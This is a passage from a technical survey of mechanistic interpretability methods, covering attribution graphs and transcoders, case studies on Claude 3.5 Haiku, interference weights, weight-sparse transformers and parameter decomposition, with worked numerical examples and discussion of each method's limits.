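The matrix A contains the direct influences, A² contains those that pass through one intermediate node, and so on. Suppose an output gets 0.6 of its input from feature F and 0.4 from an error term, while F gets 0.75 from a token and 0.25 from another error term. The token's influence on the output is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, and the error terms account for the remaining 0.55. The graph's replacement score is 0.45, the share of influence that researchers can trace back to the tokens. A second measure, the completeness score, gives partial credit when most of an important node's input comes from features.

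On one prompt, a graph from a CLT had a replacement score of 0.61, while a graph from separate transcoders with the same total number of features had a score of 0.37. Their completeness scores were almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.78. On another prompt, the average path length was 2.3 with the CLT and 3.7 with the separate transcoders. Default pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and lowers completeness by about 20%, but the pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

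Grouping related features makes graphs of this size readable. When the research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features for different uses of the word "digital" are active. Only the word's first letter matters here, so the researchers treat the three as a single "supernode". They tried automatic clustering, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. The LessWrong post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* also tries to automate this step, but so far only for short factual prompts on Gemma-2-2B, and its intervention tests are still to come.

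Other groups can now build such graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a library for models with public weights. It computes the edges, displays the graph and lets users set features to chosen values. Researchers from five organizations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs.

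*CLT-Forge*, one of the 2026 replications, trained CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. It reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95, and describes these results as reproducing those of closed implementations. Training a CLT with 65,536 features per layer for the Llama model took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs, an amount of computing that many university groups can obtain. However, the CLTs explained only 70 to 80 percent of the variance in the MLP outputs, and high graph scores do not establish that the graphs describe the right mechanism.

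*DifFRACT* (2026) applies the approach to FLUX.1[schnell], an image-generation model. It replaces 32 MLP layers with transcoders all at once, without error terms, and compares the resulting images with the original model's on 512 prompts. The layers that process the text prompt were easier to imitate than those that process the image, probably because the text layers change their input less.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

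Given "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95. The attribution graph contains several parallel paths. In the path for the last digits, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Another path estimates the size of the sum. Features for "about 30" and "about 59" lead, through features that combine rough magnitudes, to one for a sum near 92. A third path has intermediate precision. The paths meet in features for sums ending in 95, which promote the answer.

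Ameisen and colleagues call the features for combinations of inputs, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9, lookup table features. The model needs this intermediate step because a single feature that adds a contribution from each number and fires whenever the total is positive can't detect only the sum 5. It would have to fire for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both totals would have to be positive. But these two totals add up to the same amount as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, since the same four contributions appear in both pairs. At least one of the other totals must then be positive too, so the feature also fires for a sum of 4 or 6.

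Addition is unusual because the researchers could check every case. They ran all 10,000 problems that add two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active. Using these plots, they corrected several names they had given features based on ordinary text. For example, they had mistaken the feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 for one that represents sums ending in 5, because a 5 followed in the passages they read. Similar mistakes would be harder to notice for vaguer concepts, such as harmful requests, because no complete set of cases exists.

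One test of the graph is to set groups of features to the negative of their original values. Suppressing the features for the ending 6 in this way weakened the whole last-digit path and left the estimate of size mostly intact, as the graph predicts. The model answered 98. The first digit still comes from the estimate of size, and the 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the ending 9 had replaced the missing 6. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the ending 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 is 12, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly separates the two paths, but it doesn't predict exactly what happens when one of them is suppressed.

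### Why a head attended where it did

Freezing attention patterns makes the edges linear, but the graph no longer shows how the patterns were computed. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the attribution graph, strong edges run from the first "Sally" to the output, showing that the model copied the name but not how the repeated "Aunt" led it to attend to "Sally". Elhage and colleagues had already explained that part of induction in small models. The same problem occurs with multiple-choice questions. When the model correctly picks option B, the graph traces the answer to the letter B in the question without showing how the model identified B as correct.

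Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add the missing part. An attention score is bilinear in the two stream vectors, so they use sparse autoencoders to write each vector as a sum of features and then multiply out:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ kⱼ (vᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ) + terms with biases and errors

Here qᵢ is the strength of feature i at the token that attends, and kⱼ is the strength of feature j at the token it attends to. 100 active features on each side give 10,000 pairs, which the researchers sort by size. Luger and colleagues used this method on the rhyming head.

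Kamath and colleagues also need to know which heads matter for a given edge. The number of paths through heads grows exponentially with depth, so they train an autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer. Each edge then crosses only one attention layer, and they can divide it among that layer's heads. The drawback is that these autoencoders replace the transcoders, so the edges through MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

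For "Aunt Sally", the method recovers both steps of induction. At the first "Sally", some heads match a feature for first names with a feature for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", and copy the information that "Aunt" came before. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" because it has features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from these heads' keys, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. This required changing 3 to 10 percent of all heads, apparently because others took over when only a few stopped attending. When the researchers froze the remaining attention patterns, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough.

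On the multiple-choice question, the heads respond to "correct answer" features at the right option, and they respond more strongly when the context calls for a choice. The researchers could not trace how those features arise because error terms obscure the inputs they receive from other tokens.

The model answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Some heads attend from the color to "banana" when the two match, and others do so when they don't. Features for yellow and banana raise the attention scores of the first kind of head and lower those of the second, while features for red and banana do the opposite. Replacing the yellow feature with a red one in the heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to recall the right color first and then compare it with the one given, but they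 found no clear evidence of this. The same heads also seem to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

These results answer much of the objection about frozen attention, but they explain each score separately, while softmax makes a token's attention weight depend on the other tokens' scores too. The method does not automatically identify which other tokens' low scores mattered. The explanation of a single score can also be incomplete. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* calculates how much of a score the paper's own features leave unexplained, and this remainder is worth reporting alongside any list of the largest feature pairs.

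### Missing and inactive features

Error terms can hide an entire computation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a garbled request to write malware, which the model refused. Features related to refusal were active just before the answer, but the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from because almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error terms. This is probably because such unusual text differs too much from the transcoder's training data.

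Larger dictionaries reduce the errors, though with diminishing returns. In the tests on the research model, moving from separate transcoders to a cross-layer transcoder improved the graph scores more than adding features did. Keeping the errors as visible nodes prevents a researcher from mistaking a partial graph for a complete one, though it doesn't explain the errors.

A graph that shows only active features can also miss an inactive one that matters. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. If the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the important event may be that a "can't answer" feature stayed inactive, which the graph would not show. The researchers address this by comparing pairs of prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about the invented Michael Batkin, and including features that are active on either. This works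 when someone already has an idea of what to compare. They suggest that a more general search could look for features that become active when just one other feature is removed.

### Features that change with the size of the dictionary

A larger dictionary tends to divide a general feature into more specific ones. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, although many features promote "during" in some of these contexts. The larger the CLT, the fewer contexts each feature seemed to cover. A general feature can also stop activating on cases that have their own specific features, so that, for instance, a feature for American cities excludes New York and Los Angeles.

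It is therefore hard to treat any one dictionary as the list of the model's features. A smaller dictionary may have more general features but captures less of the computation. Grouping features by hand restores the general concept for one prompt, but this takes a lot of work, and a different subset of the group may be active on the next prompt. Several researchers have proposed "Matryoshka" autoencoders, which learn features at several levels of generality together, and others train a second autoencoder on the features of the first. Ameisen and colleagues expect a solution to need some hierarchy of this kind.

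### A substitute can work differently from the model

A transcoder learns to match the outputs of MLP layers, but different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. Even a transcoder that made no errors on its training text might compute a different function on other text. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how closely a transcoder's mechanism matches that of the MLP layers it replaces.

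Cross-layer features make this problem more likely. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph for the Copenhagen prompt shows features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The CLT replaces these repeated steps with features that write to many layers at once, so the steps no longer appear in the graph. If the original model goes through them, the shorter graph is easier to read but less faithful.

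The substitute model matches the original step by step on one prompt because the error terms guarantee it, so this match is no evidence of faithfulness. The researchers therefore tested faithfulness by perturbing the models. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in the graph and measured the effect on later features. The sizes of these effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influences in the graph. In a broader test, they made the same change to both models. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized error of about 0.4. The differences grew from layer to layer, especially in the size of the effects. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on direction and much worse on size.

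These tests support reading short stretches of a graph more than long ones. The interventions in the case studies are also weaker tests than they seem. When the researchers suppress feature A with attention frozen, its direct effect on feature B follows almost automatically from how they calculate the edge. It is more informative to check whether the change in B then affects feature C and the output. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, often had to push them well below zero to see an effect, and chose the range of layers where the effect was largest. Such an experiment can confirm that a group pushes the output in the expected direction, but it provides little evidence about whether the individual edges have the right size.

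One proposal is to train transcoders directly for mechanistic faithfulness, or to look for other dictionaries that are faithful by design. Using a separate transcoder for each layer does not easily improve faithfulness. After a perturbation, per-layer transcoders matched the original model about as well as cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) did, and in the largest per-layer transcoders, errors accumulated slightly faster over several layers.

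### From one prompt to many

A model may reach the same output by different mechanisms on different prompts. Marks and colleagues found this when they automatically grouped passages on which Pythia-70M seemed to do the same thing and built a circuit for each group. In one group, the model continued sequences, for example by predicting "4" after text containing "A3" and a later "A". The circuit contained general features for counting upwards, but also narrow ones that detected the repeated "A" and copied the 3. In another group, the model predicted "to" for two separate grammatical reasons. A graph for a single passage might have shown only one of these mechanisms.

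*Circuit Insights* offers a partial remedy. For a given feature, its CircuitLens method samples 100 texts across the whole range of activation strengths and records which earlier features and heads contributed on each. It then compares the texts by the overlap of their contributors:

overlap = number of shared contributors / number of contributors to either text

If one text has the contributors {a, b, c} and another has {b, c, d}, the overlap is 2/4 = 0.5. Texts with similar contributors form a cluster, and a language model describes each cluster before combining the descriptions. A feature that fires for two different reasons can then receive two explanations, which might have been mixed together if the feature were explained from a list of its strongest examples. The method describes one feature at a time, so it does not produce a circuit for a whole behavior.

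The dot products between decoders and encoders do not change with the prompt, so researchers can use them to look beyond individual prompts without collecting more. However, *Circuit Insights* finds that connections that look strong in these weights do not always hold in context.

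## Reading weights between dictionary features and in sparse models

A grid of weights in InceptionV1 applies to every photograph, while an attribution graph covers only one prompt. To find explanations that apply to all prompts, several groups have studied the part of each edge in the graph that stays the same across prompts. Other researchers have trained models with simpler weights or split a trained model's weights into simpler parts.

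### The global weight between two features

For a source feature s and a target feature t in a later layer, the global weight is the dot product of the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector:

w = d_s · e_t

In a cross-layer transcoder, a source feature writes to several layers, so researchers add up its decoder vectors for the layers before the target feature. Suppose the source writes (1, 0) in one layer and (0, 0.5) in the next, and the target's encoder vector is (0.4, 0.2). The decoder vectors sum to (1, 0.5), so the global weight is (1, 0.5) · (0.4, 0.2) = 0.5. Leaving normalization aside, each unit of the source's activation adds 0.5 to the target's input, whatever the text. This weight covers only the direct route at a single token, since routes through attention heads also depend on where the heads attend.

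A weight of 0.5 between two features may do nothing useful, even though it looks like the counterpart of a cell in a curve detector's grid. A dictionary has many more features than the stream has coordinates, so their directions overlap, as in the example of three features in a plane. Training reduces an overlap only if the overlap makes predictions worse. Suppose the source is active on Hebrew text and the target on Java code. On Hebrew text the source pushes the target up, but the target's other inputs keep it well below its threshold, so it stays at zero. The large weight between them doesn't make predictions worse, so training doesn't reduce it.

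In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah and colleagues point out that even a perfect dictionary would have this problem. The model has to pass the features through a residual stream with too few dimensions, which forces the weights between them into superposition as well. They add that avoiding interference weights was Anthropic's main reason for studying attribution graphs. A graph shows only features that are active on the prompt, so it leaves out most of the interference.

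### Correcting for features that are rarely active together

A simple correction multiplies each global weight by the share of inputs on which both features are active:

| Pair | Global weight | Active together | Corrected weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 |

Pair A has three times the raw weight of pair B, but after the correction pair B's weight is about 17 times larger.

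Ameisen and colleagues found that many global weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku connect two features that were never active together in millions of tokens. They used corrections that also account for how strongly the features fire. Expected residual attribution (ERA) averages the source's contribution to the target over a dataset, and a target-weighted version, TWERA, counts contributions more when the target is strongly active. *Circuit Insights* reports that the TWERA weights often differed substantially from the raw ones, so the result is sensitive to the choice of dataset.

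All these corrections need data, so the corrected weights depend on that data as well as on the model's weights. If pair B had a rate of 0.05 on web pages and 0.001 on computer code, its corrected weight on code would be only 0.0003. A connection that matters only in rare situations could disappear from the list, although finding such connections is one reason to read weights.

Counting joint activity also handles inhibition badly. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are never active together, and the correction reduces the weight between them to zero. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, it would shrink the weights through which features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features, and more effective suppression would shrink them further.

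### Testing the correction in vision transformers

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, tested the simple correction on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. They trained cross-layer transcoders on three models: CLIP, trained on images and captions; DINO, trained on images without labels; and a ViT trained on ImageNet's labels.

The test used 50 random ImageNet classes. For each class, the researchers ranked the earlier features, which they call concepts, by their corrected weights. They set the top ten to their average activations and measured how often the model still classified the images correctly. They repeated the test with concepts ranked by raw weight, by co-activation alone, and at random.

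| Model | Unchanged | Corrected weights | Raw weights | Co-activation alone | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Supervised ViT | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

In all three models, the corrected weights identified the concepts whose removal did the most damage. For CLIP, they did much better than either the uncorrected weights or the co-activation rates alone. The weights and the co-activation statistics therefore each contain information that the other lacks.

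Removing ten random concepts raised CLIP's accuracy from 0.60 to 0.66, although the paper describes the effect of random removal as minimal. If an arbitrary change can shift the average over 50 classes by 0.06, DINO's difference of 0.05 between corrected and raw weights is weak evidence, while CLIP's difference of 0.26 is much harder to attribute to chance. The test also concerns concepts rather than connections, and a concept can matter for a class through a route other than the one its largest weight suggests. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their global graphs don't fully capture causal relations. Their transcoders also cover mainly the MLP layers and reflect attention only indirectly.

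They used the graphs to look for shortcuts, cues a model relies on even though they don't define the class. A likely shortcut has a high global weight to the class but is rarely active together with it in a varied set of images. In the supervised ViT, the search found graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, which match shortcuts from earlier work. But interference also produces large weights between features that are rarely active together, so a researcher would have to remove each suspected shortcut from real images, or from the model's activations, to test whether the model uses it.

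### Measuring interference in a one-layer transformer

Olah and colleagues discuss two ways to define interference. The first is the difference between the observed weights and the ideal weights the model would have if it had enough dimensions. The second counts a weight as interference if removing it doesn't raise the loss. These definitions can give different results for the same weight. If a weight should be 1 but is 1.3, then 0.3 of it is interference under the first definition, while the whole weight is probably useful under the second.

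They first trained a small network to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then recover them. The useful weights here connect each feature to itself. When the researchers trained a second copy from a different random start, these weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy did not predict those in the other. The useful weights also stood out by size. In a second network, which compressed a more complicated circuit with 128 features into 16 dimensions, the sizes of the useful and interference weights overlapped, as they appear to do in a real language model. The researchers ask readers to treat all of these results as preliminary.

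Turner, Wu and Batson looked for interference in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026). They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder and multiplied out every connection between tokens, positions, features and logits, which produced about 331 million weights.

One of these connects the token "IN" directly to the logit of "utions". It is the largest direct weight from "IN" to any next token, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight only makes predictions worse. It does little damage because other paths outweigh it. For example, after reading "ACETYLCHOLIN", the model correctly predicts the final "E".

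The researchers scored weights in two ways. A weight's helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove it, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Computing this accurately takes a lot of text. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much it changes the predictions, for better or worse:

effectiveness = ½ · average of Var_p(a)

Here a contains the weight's contributions to all the logits on a given token, and the variance uses the model's predicted probabilities p. If a weight adds a to a single logit whose token has probability p, the expression inside the average is ½a²p(1 − p). Adding 3 to the logit of a token with probability 0.00001 gives 0.000045, while adding 1 to the logit of a token with probability 0.3 gives 0.105, which is over 2,000 times as large.

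A weight's raw size was an unreliable guide to whether it was helpful. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights promote pieces of Chinese characters and are helpful. But for a feature that responds to the ends of French words, the largest weights promote Arabic script and are ineffective or harmful. Effectiveness was a better guide because the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, though helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range.

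Removing the least effective 70 percent of weights raised the loss by about 0.01, compared with the model's training loss of about 3.33. This still leaves around 100 million weights. In a random sample of 7,765, nearly half were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that the most helpful 2.4 percent would account for 90 percent of the total benefit, but that is about 8 million weights, almost three times the number of parameters in the model.

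Interference therefore explains only part of the difficulty. Even if a researcher could delete every useless weight, this single-layer model would still have too many to read. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better filter would not help much, and that the model needs to be described in different units. Their model was small and still improving when training ended, so the exact proportions may not carry over to larger models. Measuring larger models certainly takes more computation. A dictionary with 10 million features has 100 trillion ordered pairs, too many to remove one at a time.

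### WeightLens: naming features from their weights

A more modest goal is to name each feature from its weights without mapping the whole circuit. *Circuit Insights* introduces a method called WeightLens that does this for transcoder features:

1. Multiply the feature's encoder vector by the token embeddings to find tokens that should activate it, and its decoder vector by the unembedding to find tokens it promotes. Keep only extreme values.
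2. Compute the global weights from features in earlier layers. Where one is extreme, add the tokens that describe the earlier feature to the list of candidates.
3. Run the model on each candidate token and discard those that don't activate the feature.

For connections between features, "extreme" means at least 3 standard deviations above the average. For tokens, the threshold is 4 or 4.5. If a feature's incoming weights average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a weight of 0.3 counts as extreme because it is 6 standard deviations above the average, while a weight of 0.1 is only 2 above and doesn't count. The third step matters because size alone can mislead. It uses the model's activations on single tokens rather than on a dataset, and it doesn't need a language model to write the descriptions.

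WeightLens found validated descriptions for 58.8 percent of the features in GPT-2 small, 32.7 percent in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4 percent in Llama-3.2-1B. For about 250 Gemma features per layer, its descriptions did at least as well as those based on activating text by two measures: whether another model could use them to write text that activates the feature, and whether the feature responded more to that text than to random text. They did worse on a measure of how often the feature fires on unrelated text, probably because many features also depend on context, which WeightLens ignores.

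The features WeightLens can't describe are mostly those that depend on context, which are especially common in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama. Descriptions based on activating text were also poor for these features, so the difficulty isn't only in reading the weights. WeightLens can interpret features without looking at inputs when they stand for particular words, but researchers already found those features the easiest to understand.

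### Training transformers with few weights

Since an ordinary transformer has too many useful weights, one option is to train a model with fewer. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers at OpenAI trained models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can therefore read from and write to only a few coordinates of the stream, which prevents the model from spreading a concept over many neurons. Those coordinates often have a meaning, unlike the ones in an ordinary transformer.

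To compare these models with dense ones, the researchers wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that could do it with all the others held at their average activations. At equal overall loss, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in the dense model.

The circuit for closing a Python string has to match the closing quotation mark to the opening one, which can be single or double. An early MLP layer turns the opening mark into two signals. The first is positive for either kind of mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal as a key, so it attends to the opening mark, and the second as a value, so it copies the type. The circuit uses only 9 of the 41 connections between its main components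 and the rest of the network. A researcher could conceivably find the circuit from those 41 weights without knowing the task, much as one could with a neuron in InceptionV1.

The researchers used a circuit for closing nested lists to predict a mistake the model would make. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages the detections over the text so far, and compares the average with a threshold. With invented numbers, two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, which passes a threshold of 0.15. Two brackets among 20 tokens give 0.1, which falls below the threshold, so the model should treat the nested list as a flat one. The real model failed on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is strong evidence for the reading, because the researchers derived the failure from the circuit before they saw it. But the circuit's 6 channels have 283 connections to the rest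 of the network, so it would be hard to find without starting from a known task.

At a fixed size, making a model's weights sparser makes its circuits simpler but its predictions worse. Larger models improve both, but the researchers have not managed to scale beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of equal ability, and the researchers do not expect them ever to match frontier models.

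According to Turner and colleagues, Drori repeated the sparse training and found that the resulting circuits were small and interpretable but could be unfaithful to what the model computes. Holding the rest of the network at its average activations can hide a part that matters only when its activation varies, and the OpenAI researchers agree that removing parts this way is an imperfect test.

They also trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar experiment on predicting a colon at the end of a line had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary, but bridges might let researchers study one narrow kind of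 behavior in a large model without building an equally capable sparse one.

### Describing individual weights

The OpenAI circuits are specific to chosen tasks, and a weight that closes strings in one context may do something else in another. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) took single weights from MLP layers and studied when each one matters across the whole range of training text.

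The researchers set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. They gave these places to a language model, which wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, such as one that picks out letters after a quotation mark. To score a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule holds, and then only where it doesn't. Suppose setting the weight to zero everywhere raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it where the rule holds lowers the loss to 2.001, that recovers 90 percent of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss to 2.008, that recovers 20 percent. The score is the lower of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8, and a weight needs at least 0.75 to count as interpretable. The rule must also hold in no more than half of all places, because otherwise a rule could pass by being true almost everywhere.

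| Model | Same text | New text | Reliable over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages are shares of the non-zero weights. The last column is the most informative, because a rule can fit one sample by luck. Dense models do fairly well on the text the rules came from, but almost none of their weights pass the strictest test. Drori's two models have the same architecture and training text, so the difference between them is good evidence that sparsity itself helps. Still, only about 15 percent of the non-zero weights in the best model have a reliable rule. Among the weights whose removal affects the loss most, roughly a quarter do.

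A rule of this kind describes only when a weight matters, while a curve detector's grid in InceptionV1 also shows what the weight contributes to the neuron and why.

### Replacing the activation function with a product

Activation functions are the other reason that weights in an MLP layer don't multiply out. A bilinear MLP has none. Each of its neurons computes two weighted sums of the stream and multiplies them:

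aₖ = (wₖ · x)(vₖ · x)

Llama's neurons also multiply two sums, but apply an activation function to one of them first. Without that function, the layer's effect in any output direction is a sum of products of pairs of inputs, which fits in a single matrix Q:

output = xᵀQx = λ₁(e₁ · x)² + λ₂(e₂ · x)² + …

Each eigenvector e of Q is an input direction, and its eigenvalue λ gives the strength and sign of the layer's response to that direction. This decomposition is exact and requires no data.

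For example, a neuron that multiplies the first coordinate by the second has a matrix with 0.5 in the two off-diagonal entries. Its eigenvalues are 0.5 and −0.5, with eigenvectors along (1, 1) and (1, −1). For the input (3, 2), the first eigenvector contributes 0.5 × 25/2 = 6.25 and the second contributes −0.5 × 1/2 = −0.25, which sum to 3 × 2 = 6. The eigenvectors show that the neuron responds when the two coordinates have the same sign.

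Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim mention analyses of bilinear MLPs by Pearce and colleagues (2024) as recent work that extracts circuits directly from weight matrices. These analyses are exact for only one layer at a time. A second bilinear layer multiplies the products of the first, so the output depends on groups of four inputs, and the group size doubles with each further layer. The eigenvectors the analyses find are orthogonal, but a model's features need not be. The designer also has to choose bilinear layers before training or retrain the model afterwards.

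### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition starts from an ordinary trained model and divides its weight matrices into parts. Bushnaq and colleagues write each matrix as a sum of subcomponents:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each subcomponent reads one direction, V, and writes one direction, U. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms in superposition.

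A matrix has infinitely many decompositions of this form. To choose one, the researchers train a second network to predict, for every token, how important each subcomponent is on a scale from 0 to 1. Training rewards low importance, but the original model must also keep its predictions when any combination of the unimportant subcomponents is partly or completely removed. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to a logit and another adds −3. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the logit by 3, so both count as important. Testing every combination is impossible, so training uses random ones and also searches for the one that disrupts the predictions most. The method is called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) after this search.

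The researchers applied it to their model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the embedding and unembedding. Of 38,912 subcomponents, 9,972 stayed in use, and on average 205 of them mattered at a given token. When the researchers kept only those that mattered, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12 percent of its training. Much of the model's ability therefore depends on parts that the decomposition rates as unimportant.

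It also fails when a search for the most damaging combination runs long enough. On a standard measure of divergence, the predictions differed from the original model's by 0.83 after 20 search steps and by 25 after 160, compared with 67 when every weight matrix is zero. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search would not be desirable either, but they don't give an agreed level that would be enough. Some subcomponents also seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on the sign of their input.

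VPD's subcomponents gave better predictions than transcoders that replaced all four MLP layers, for the same number of active parts. This comparison gave VPD an advantage because it trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally train on each layer's output. When both methods trained on the same objective, VPD no longer did consistently better, though its performance dropped less than that of transcoders when tested on an objective it hadn't trained on. VPD also splits general features into narrower ones less often.

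A subcomponent is part of the model's own weights, so a researcher can edit it directly. Bushnaq and colleagues rewrote weights by hand to change how their model predicts emoticons. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduced the computation needed for decomposition by looking only for the parts that process chosen inputs and leaving everything else in one large component. They extracted the part of a four-block transformer that handles CSS, the language for styling web pages, using about 7 percent of the computation needed to decompose the full model. In a 12-block transformer, they removed and rewired memorized sequences and report negligible side effects on other text.

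Parameter decomposition does not remove interference. Multiplying one subcomponent's output direction by a later one's input direction gives a virtual weight through the same crowded residual stream, and Turner and colleagues expect this weight to contain similar noise. Finding the subcomponents and deciding which ones matter at a given token also requires data.

### Choosing between the approaches

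| Approach | What it needs | Main cost | Largest demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected global weights | A trained transcoder and a dataset | Number of feature pairs | Weights computed for Claude 3.5 Haiku; tests by removing concepts in three vision transformers |
| WeightLens | A trained transcoder | Misses features that depend on context | Names for about a third of Gemma-2-2B's features |
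| Weight-sparse training | A new model | 100 to 1,000 times the computation | Short tasks in Python, tens of millions of non-zero weights |
| Parameter decomposition | An existing model and its training text | A long training run | All weight matrices of a 67-million-parameter model except the embeddings; selected sequences in a 12-block model |

For an existing language model of normal size, only the first two approaches are practical today. A researcher who already has a transcoder can compute a feature's largest global weights in seconds and use them as guesses. The researcher then has to check each guess on text where the source feature is active. If removing the source feature there has no effect on the target feature, even a large weight is probably interference.

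Sparse models give the most complete readings, and they suit questions about how transformers tend to solve a problem. The failure on long nested lists also appeared in dense models, which suggests that at least some of what researchers learn from sparse models is general. Parameter decomposition is more promising for questions about one particular model, especially when the aim is to change it. Its full version has so far worked on a model thousands of times smaller than GPT-3, and the targeted version is the first sign that researchers may be able to understand one part of a model without decomposing all of it.
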